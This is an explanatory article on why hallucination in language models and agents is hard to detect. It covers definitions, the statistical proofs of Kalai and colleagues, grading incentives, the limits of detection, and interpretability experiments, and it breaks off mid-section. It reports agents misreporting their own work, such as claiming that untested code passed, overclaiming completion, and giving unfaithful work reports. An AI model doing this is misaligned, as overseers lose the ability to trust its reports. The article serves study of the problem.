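# Why hallucination in AI agents is hard to detect and prevent: missing metrics, overconfidence and ambiguous prompts

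## What counts as a hallucination in an answer and in an agent's work

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents without signalling doubt. The word was used more narrowly before chatbots became common. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave the standard definition as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the system worked from. Usage has since widened, and definitions still differ from paper to paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as hallucinations both invented precedents in legal briefs and a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Researchers now also apply the word to agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. An agent's false statement may be a line in a plan that no person ever reads, and the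 agent acts on it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

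P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents truth. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is very likely to come next, and the model spreads probability over dates whether or not its training text ever contained the right one. Cossio (2025) likewise notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that accuracy is not the explicit goal of the process, and that a sentence is correct when the likely continuation happens to be true. Lowering the randomness makes the answers more uniform, but the most likely date can still be wrong.

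In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections (its weights) to improve its predictions. The resulting base model approximates the distribution of the text it has processed. Post-training then shapes the base model into something people can use. Developers may continue training on a chosen set of examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human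 preferences between answers or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or a piece of code works.

Post-training removes some falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues give conspiracy theories and common misconceptions as examples. But both kinds of reward can still favor a guess over admitting ignorance. A person comparing two answers may prefer the more confident one without being able to check it. An automatic check that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else gives zero for "I don't know". If a guess is right with probability p, it earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the benchmarks developers use to judge their models score answers this way.

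### Errors against the world and errors against the source

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts, and a faithfulness error is a statement or action that conflicts with the instructions, the source text or what the agent has observed. "Charles Lindbergh was the first to walk on the moon", one of Cossio's examples, is a factuality error that can be recognised without seeing the prompt. If a news article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary states that the regulator rejected it, the summary is both unfaithful and false. An unfaithful summary can also be true, if it corrects a mistake in the article without noting the correction. The distinction matters because a checker needs knowledge of the world to find a factuality error, but needs the document or the record of the work to find a faithfulness error.

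Four labels recur for what the error is about:

- **Factual.** Asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each produced a different title, and none gave the right title or year.
- **Logical.** A summary gives a person's year of birth as 1980 and a few lines later as 1975. One of the two must be wrong, and a reader can tell without looking anything up.
- **Temporal.** A model whose training text ends in one year names, as the current holder of an office, someone who left it the year after. The statement was true once.
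- **Multimodal.** A model describes a medical image and reports a finding that the image does not show, an example from *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*.

The labels for types of hallucination overlap. Cossio's example of a temporal error is the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. That claim was never true, so it could equally be labelled a factual error.

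### What changes when the model runs as an agent

An agent is the same kind of model with software around it that lets it search the web, run code, fill in forms and keep notes. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent has a goal g but cannot see the true state of its environment, so it works from a belief bₜ about that state. It uses the belief and the goal to make a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), then uses the belief and the plan to choose an action, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ), typically a tool call. The action may or may not change the environment. The agent then receives an observation oₜ₊₁, which shows only part of the new state, stores the action and the observation in memory, updates its belief to bₜ₊₁, and repeats the loop.

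In a language-model agent, much of that belief is text: the request, earlier plans, tool calls and their results. An agent run is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and observations on one task. A false statement in an ordinary answer goes no further than that answer, where a reader may catch it, but in an agent run it becomes input to the next prediction. Lin and colleagues stress that such errors can spread and accumulate over many steps before anything reaches the user.

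An agent's hallucination can take the form of an action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as hallucinated when it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the environment shows, such as clicking a button that is not on the page. The paper separates these from actions that are merely wrong, and one of its cases contains both. An agent had to notify two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about invalid passwords. After writing to Mike, it issued a malformed click and failed to open the chat with Mark. That was a plain mistake, which the paper attributes to limited knowledge of how web pages work. The next observation showed Mike's chat still open, but the agent proceeded as though it had reached Mark's and sent Mark's password information to Mike. The second action is the hallucination, because it contradicted what the model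 had just been shown.

An agent may also call a tool that does not exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen a "delete file" command in a thousand records and emits an unregistered "wipe disk" command. An agent can also misdescribe its own work. The most familiar case is reporting that a test passed when the agent never ran it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

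That last claim might have been true, but nobody, including the agent, had checked it. The definition of hallucination therefore has to cover unsupported statements as well as false ones.

### Lies, flagged guesses and reasonable readings

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive, whereas a hallucination requires neither the belief nor the intent. The text alone rarely shows which of the two a false statement is. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* treats cases in which a model "lies" (the paper's quotation marks) in pursuit of a reward as a separate mechanism. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent overclaims, whatever the motive, when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own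 context contradicts, such as having read a file it never opened. The paper distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination, which it defines as an error against the input or against world knowledge. Under the wider definition of hallucination used for agents, an overclaim is a faithfulness error, but more evidence is needed to determine whether something like intent lay behind it.

A wrong answer that comes with a warning, such as "I am not sure, but it may have been 1887", is not a hallucination, because the reader knows to check it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) similarly reserve the word for confident incorrect answers and put hedged answers and refusals into a separate class of expressed uncertainty. Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is abstention. For an agent, the equivalent is to stop and hand the decision back.

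Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers, so a single wrong answer doesn't disprove it. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds the actual success rate. A model can express confidence in words or actions, so an agent that pays for a ticket has shown considerable confidence even if its wording is tentative.

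Hallucination is hardest to define when the request is unclear. An underspecified request leaves out something needed to choose the right answer or action, or has several reasonable readings. A model hallucinates if it picks one of those readings and presents its choice as something the user asked for, but picking one is not in itself a false claim. Some definitions are stricter. Zhang and colleagues count acting on "extrapolated user intentions that go beyond the stated task" as unfaithful, and Lin and colleagues class misreadings of a vague goal as reasoning hallucinations. These definitions have the advantage of catching damage where it starts. But they also hold the model responsible for gaps that only the user could have filled, and an agent that never went beyond the literal request would be of little use.

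Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because it means a perception without a stimulus, and language models perceive nothing. They propose "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect details that the person producing them does not recognise as incorrect. Others favour "fabrication". Neither term has replaced "hallucination", and researchers use "confabulation" in two different senses. The semantic-entropy paper uses it for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for answers that stay wrong under every rewording they try.

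### A trip to Portland

Suppose a user in Chicago writes to an agent, "Book me flights and a hotel for the Portland conference next month, nothing too pricey." The user means a fisheries meeting in Portland, Maine, on 10–12 November, but doesn't mention fisheries, Maine, the exact dates or a price limit.

The agent searches the web for conferences in Portland in November and finds a software conference in Portland, Oregon, in the same week. It writes into its plan: "The user is attending a conference in Portland, Oregon, 10–12 November." This is a guess, and quite a reasonable one, since Oregon's Portland is much the larger city. But the agent left out "probably", so from the next step on the guess appears in its context as a settled fact.

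The later steps run without errors, so nothing exposes the mistake. The flight search accepts the Oregon airport code because the code is valid. A check that the tool exists and that its inputs have the right form, which the tool-hallucination paper calls for, would find no problem. The agent then gets fares and a list of hotels near the convention centre, and these fit the plan because the agent took its queries from the plan. It picks a mid-priced room without opening the cancellation terms, pays, and reports: "All set for the Portland conference. You fly out on 9 November and return on the 13th, and your hotel is near the venue, with free cancellation."

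"Free cancellation" is a hallucination in the plain sense because nothing in the run supports it. "Portland" is harder to classify. It is true of the booking and repeats the user's own word, so the user assumes it means Portland, Maine, and is satisfied. A person who went through the whole run would find the agent's guess in a minute. But people delegate tasks to avoid doing that, and a person who reads only the report has almost no chance of finding the guess unless the word "venue" prompts a question.

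The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed planning and booking travel among the things agents could not do, but its evidence is from before December 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026. In any case, the example assumes an agent that can carry out every step.

The same problem arises in software work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's report often becomes the main account of what it changed. In one of their cases, a user had complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and stated that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. But the code called a routine that discarded every instruction to the database because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the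 server and met the same errors. That user could check the agent's claim by running the program again, whereas the traveller has to wait for the airline's confirmation email and may not find out until they reach the airport.

The Portland run is hard to score because no agreed measure exists. A test that checks for a valid flight and a valid hotel booking would pass it. A test that compares the report with the record of the run would flag the cancellation terms but probably not the city, while the user would consider the whole run a failure.

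Overconfidence makes the guess about the city and the invented cancellation terms harder to catch. The agent states both in the same tone as the flight dates, which it had read on a page. The wording therefore doesn't help a reader or a detector (a method that scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination) tell them apart.

The request was also ambiguous. Asking "Oregon or Maine?" would have prevented the worst mistake, and Lin and colleagues recommend that agents ask such questions. But the request also left open the airline, the departure time, the seat and the meaning of "pricey", and a user who has to answer all of those questions may save little effort by using an agent. It is still unclear which gaps an agent should ask about and how it could recognise them before it spends the money.

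## What the proofs say about why plausible text wins over true text

The agent in the Portland example presented a guess as fact. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave two explanations for this kind of behaviour. The first is that pretraining produces a model that makes errors even if the training text contains none, and the second is that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. The first explanation is a theorem about base models, while the second combines a short proof with an argument about how developers choose between models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises both explanations and adds an experiment.

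### From generating statements to classifying them

Proving that base models must make errors is hard because some models never do. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But both are bad at predicting text in general, which is what pretraining trains models to do. The proof therefore has to show that a model that predicts text well will sometimes produce falsehoods.

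Kalai and colleagues get there through a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are false, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every text: it labels a statement valid if the probability is above a fixed cut-off. A well-fitted model that rarely generated errors would also be good at this labelling. So if the labelling cannot be done well, for instance because nothing in the training text separates the true statements from the false ones, the model will generate errors. The exact result is

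err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V| / |E| − δ

- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets.
- err is the probability that a text generated by the model belongs to E.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the half-and-half pile that the model labels wrongly when the cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the probability that the model generates a text above the cut-off and the probability that the training source does.

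The only assumption about the training source is that it never produces an error. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, it wrongly labels the statement valid. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the labelling error. The model can also mislabel a true statement by giving it a probability at or below the cut-off. If a share q of the training text is mislabelled this way, that text makes up q/2 of the pile. Apart from the discrepancy δ, the model must also generate text at or below the cut-off with probability q. Little of that probability can fall on true statements, because there are at most |V| of them there and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

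Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One date is right, so |V| = 1 and |E| = 364. Each date has probability 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test examples, so errᵢᵢᵥ = 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ = 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

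If "I don't know" also counts as valid, a model that always gives that answer has an error rate of zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model puts all its probability on a sentence that never appears in this example's training text, which raises δ to 1. A model can therefore avoid errors, but only by departing from the statistics of its training text.

Pretraining works against such a departure. If the model put too much or too little total probability above the cut-off, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, so training that has settled at a local optimum should leave δ small. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this, though they covered only multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and the same model was less so after reinforcement learning. The proof does not rely on models writing one token at a time, so the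 bound would also apply to a different architecture that fitted the same text equally well.

### Facts that the training text mentions once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur in millions of documents, but no rule lets it derive a person's birthday from their name.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already worked out this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the later theorem grew from it. Their example is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so software that suggests the next word on a phone should treat them as likely. But if a model makes one up, it is almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala proved that when a model is calibrated and the facts are arbitrary in this way, the share of its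 generated facts that are false is close to or above the share of facts in the training data that occur exactly once. If half of the facts in the training data occur once, about half or more of the facts the model generates will be false.

Counting the facts that occur only once in a sample gives an estimate of how often unseen facts will come up. Alan Turing devised this method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If one in five of the statements read so far is about someone mentioned nowhere else, roughly one in five of the next statements will be about someone new. A model that matches its training text will make statements about facts missing from that text at the same rate, and it has no way of getting them right.

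Kalai and Vempala's model had no questions in it and no option to abstain. The 2025 paper adds both. Its "singleton rate", sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. If ten statements about birthdays include Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each, then sr = 2/10, or 20%. The theorem is that, with probability of at least 99%,

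err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. Here err is the share of a base model's responses that are false, when the questions follow the same distribution as in training.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the correction terms lower this minimum to 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula guarantees no minimum.

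The theorem's bound holds even if a model memorises every birthday it has seen, including those it saw only once, because the errors fall on people whose birthdays it never saw. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that repeats the dates it has seen. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is close to sr, so the bound cannot be much stronger. Kalai and colleagues also report that a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

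The singleton argument does not explain every hallucination. Most books and articles appear many times online, in catalogues, on personal pages and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is a poor fit for this task because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The general bound covers such cases too, because a model of the wrong form also classifies badly. One example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" because the "she" or "he" is too far back, so it must err at least half the time across the two cases. Fixing this took a better model, since more data of the same kind would not have helped.

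### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think right-or-wrong grading discourages this, because a model that is 60% confident in an answer has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

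Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version prints it as 2, but the formula and the 2026 version both give 3.) At 60% confidence the expected score is now 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering pays. A threshold of 0.9 carries a penalty of 9, and a threshold of zero brings back ordinary grading.

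Several national exams deduct points for wrong answers, or once did, and some hallucination benchmarks already do. Kalai and colleagues also propose that questions state the penalty and that mainstream tests adopt this practice. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains does best under one scoring rule and a model that rarely abstains does best under another, and developers can argue about which rule is fair. If the question states it, a single model can do best under every penalty by changing how often it abstains. An examiner can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions with different penalties.

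"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. It gives a patch that fails the tests the same score as an honest statement that the model could not find a fix. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply can score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

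Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how grading by accuracy can favor a model that makes far more errors. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 per error, o4-mini's average score would be −0.56 and GPT-5-mini's −0.05.

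The experiment, run in February 2026, tested a simple remedy on four frontier models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question with and without this check. The questions did not mention scoring in the accuracy columns, while those in the penalty columns stated a rule equivalent to deducting one point per error.

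| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1, no check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Without the check, and with one point deducted per error, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated this rule and 0.05 when it did not. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models adjusted too little. Without the check, they scored below zero and would have done better by answering nothing.

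Kalai and colleagues also report that, when the rules were stated, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero penalty the instructions forbade abstaining, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The improvement there comes from a second attempt, not from honesty about uncertainty.

The proof shows what a test-taker should do to maximise a score, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues also claim that developers select their data, methods and models to raise such scores. This is plausible, but they support it mostly by pointing out which tests leaderboards and company reports feature. Their comparison includes a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions and scored lower on accuracy than the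 older model.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the stronger claim that hallucination cannot be eliminated from language models. They define a formal world in which the truth is a computable function, meaning some program could give the correct output for every input. A model is also a computable function, and it hallucinates wherever its output differs from the truth. They use results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn all computable functions, and conclude that a model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate.

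Proofs of this type usually use a diagonal argument. If a program can list every possible model, we can define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's answer on the second question, and so on down the list. This truth is computable, and every model on the list is wrong about it at least once. More training data will not help, because the argument applies to whatever model the training produces. Cossio concludes that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning, and therefore needs outside help from retrieval or people.

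The argument assumes that the truth could be any computable function, including one built to defeat the model, and that the model has to match it on every input. It also doesn't show how often the errors occur. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model that gives every string some positive probability will trivially hallucinate sometimes, so what matters is the rate. As its title indicates, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its importance for the same reason.

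Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their system answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues' definition would count its abstentions as mismatches with the truth, but hardly anyone would call "I don't know" a hallucination.

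The two sides are mostly proving different things. Xu and colleagues show that no model can answer everything correctly, while Kalai and colleagues show that a model can abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. The second result is the relevant one for hallucination, so the claim that hallucination is inevitable fails as stated. But the counterexample would not be a useful product, and it doesn't show that a model could answer as many questions as current chatbots do and abstain on exactly those it would have got wrong. The reply has not ended the argument. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) appeared a month later and cites Kalai and colleagues.

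### Safe output can be narrow

A related group of proofs is about what a system gives up when it avoids errors. They use a game called language generation in the limit, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A language here is any set of strings, and it can represent the set of true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its members one at a time. The algorithm has to produce new members, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for every countable list of infinite languages.

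It does so by choosing safe outputs. Suppose the possible languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the opponent has shown 4, 12 and 20. The secret language could be the multiples of 4, the even numbers or all whole numbers. Multiples of 4 belong to all three, so an algorithm that outputs only those cannot be wrong, but it leaves out half the language if the answer is the even numbers. Trying 6 would broaden the output, but 6 would be wrong if the answer is the multiples of 4. The dilemma is temporary in this easy family, because the opponent must eventually reveal the smallest member, which identifies the language, but in harder families the uncertainty never goes away.

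*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm changes over the game. Its output is broad but contains errors early on, and later it gives up breadth to stay valid, which researchers call mode collapse. The paper investigates whether any algorithm can avoid both problems. Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid output or fails to cover the full range of valid output.

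Later papers measure the trade-off. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) points out that the output of existing algorithms can have zero density in the true language, meaning it makes up a vanishing share of everything that could truthfully be said. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets the algorithm keep making errors at a fixed rate. It proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, there are families of languages that an algorithm can handle at that level but not at any stricter one. Tolerating more errors therefore makes more families feasible. The paper leaves open when a higher error rate allows more breadth, which a developer would want to know.

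A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by producing only a narrow range of text, so these results count against treating a low rate as good in itself. They do not show that today's models are anywhere near the point where making fewer errors requires producing less varied text.

### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

If models will go on producing some falsehoods, the next best option is to detect them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, add a detector to the same game. The opponent picks a true language K and a set G, which represents everything the model might output. The detector receives the members of K one by one and can check whether any given string belongs to G. After each step it guesses whether G lies entirely inside K, which would mean the model is free of hallucinations.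 It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in this sense is possible exactly when the detector could identify the language the opponent had picked. Gold and Angluin showed between the 1960s and 1980s that such identification is impossible for most families of languages when the learner is given only true examples.

A small case shows where the trouble lies. Let K be either all whole numbers or only the numbers from 1 up to some limit, and let the model output all whole numbers. The opponent shows 1 again and again. Sooner or later the detector must conclude that the limit is 1 and the model hallucinates, because that may be the truth. Then the opponent starts showing 2, and the detector has to wait and decide again. It can never tell whether a number it has not seen is false or just hasn't come up yet. (Karbasi and colleagues'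 own illustration, the family of multiples, is a slip, since the smallest number shown eventually identifies the language. The theorem does not depend on it.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable family if the detector is also given labelled falsehoods. Suppose the opponent goes through every string and labels it true or false. The detector can assume that the model does not hallucinate until it reaches a string that is labelled false and that the model can produce. If such a string exists, the detector will eventually reach it. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training detectors on errors marked by experts, and for post-training methods that use human feedback.

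The negative result applies more readily to practice than the positive one. The game leaves out prompts, disputed facts, faulty training data and limits on computing power, and a detector that fails without these complications is unlikely to succeed with them. The positive result may not hold once they are added. It also requires someone to eventually label every possible statement, and it sets no limit on how long that takes. In addition, the game is about whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a practical detector has to judge individual sentences. The theorem is a good reason to collect examples of falsehoods, but it gives no estimate of how many a detector needs or how accurate it will then be.

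### From single questions to agent runs

All these proofs assume that, given the question, a statement is either valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for context that the prompt leaves out. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the answer shows that this is an error. The choice of Portland, Oregon, is the same problem, except that the mistake can also cost money. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding such hidden context to the theory in future work.

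The framework also fits longer outputs poorly. It can treat a biography as one response and call it an error if it contains a single falsehood, but then a wrong middle initial counts as much as an invented criminal conviction. This standard is harsh for agent runs. A run of 50 independent statements, each 99% likely to be right, would contain at least one error about 39% of the time. The bounds also don't account for how steps in a real run affect each other. An early mistake can make every later step wrong, and an error message from a tool can help the agent correct itself.

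Tools also weaken the singleton argument. An agent that can search the web doesn't need to have seen a birthday in training, and Kalai and Vempala note that their result is a reason to let models consult a database of facts. They also see no clear statistical argument for why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because it could check its output against the document and discard the mistakes. This matters for agents because so many of their hallucinations are faithfulness errors. The Portland agent promised free cancellation when it could have opened the cancellation terms, so the singleton argument doesn't explain its mistake.

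The argument about incentives carries over to agents more easily. It holds for any system under right-or-wrong grading, including one with search, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Such grading also gives no credit for requests for clarification, so an agent that asks "Oregon or Maine?" scores the same as one that books the wrong city. Stating a confidence threshold would help in the test, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely specify one. A traveller who writes "nothing too pricey" has not told the agent how sure it should be before it pays.

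## Experiments on overconfidence: does a model register its own errors?

A confidence threshold helps only if the agent can estimate how likely it is to be right. Researchers have looked for such an estimate in the model's internal activity, the disagreement between its repeated answers, the confidence it states, and agents' forecasts of whether they will complete a task.

A confidence estimate can be good in two ways. It can be calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual success rate, or it can separate right answers from wrong ones even if the numbers are off. A model that is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer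 gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a very large set. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders on two small versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 to look for features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a named entity.

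The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and on unknown names. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group. The ones that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and did so for all four kinds of name. For example, one feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and another on "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist.

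Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect what the model does. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names while changing the features' strength. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and much less often when they removed that feature from the model's weights. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

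These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and they required a large intervention, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. Still, the experiment shows that the model registers an unfamiliar name and that its refusals depend partly on this. But the model may not be able to report what it has registered. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the small Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

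### How a familiar name suppresses a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how recognizing a name leads to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model out of features, mapped which features influenced which others on a single prompt, and checked the map by changing those features in the original model.

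One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model knows nothing about him. When it was simply continuing a sentence, it said pickleball. In the chat format it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The map suggests the following sequence:

1. Any message in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features.
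3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
4. Once the refusal is out of the way, the model predicts the most likely answer. The word "sport" already favors the names of sports, and what the model has stored about Jordan favors basketball.

A model can hallucinate when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features suppressed the refusal, and the model gave a title that would suit a deep-learning researcher. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features strongly enough,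 the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team who is less famous than Karpathy.

The false answer reads so well because the title came from the same process that produces true answers. The check that failed was on the name. Adding the known-answer features to the Batkin prompt similarly made the model name a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess.

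The account is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. According to a later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, telling the model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" feature on a question it could normally answer. The feature therefore depends partly on the role the model is playing, so it isn't a clean measure of what the model has stored.

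### Can a probe find the errors?

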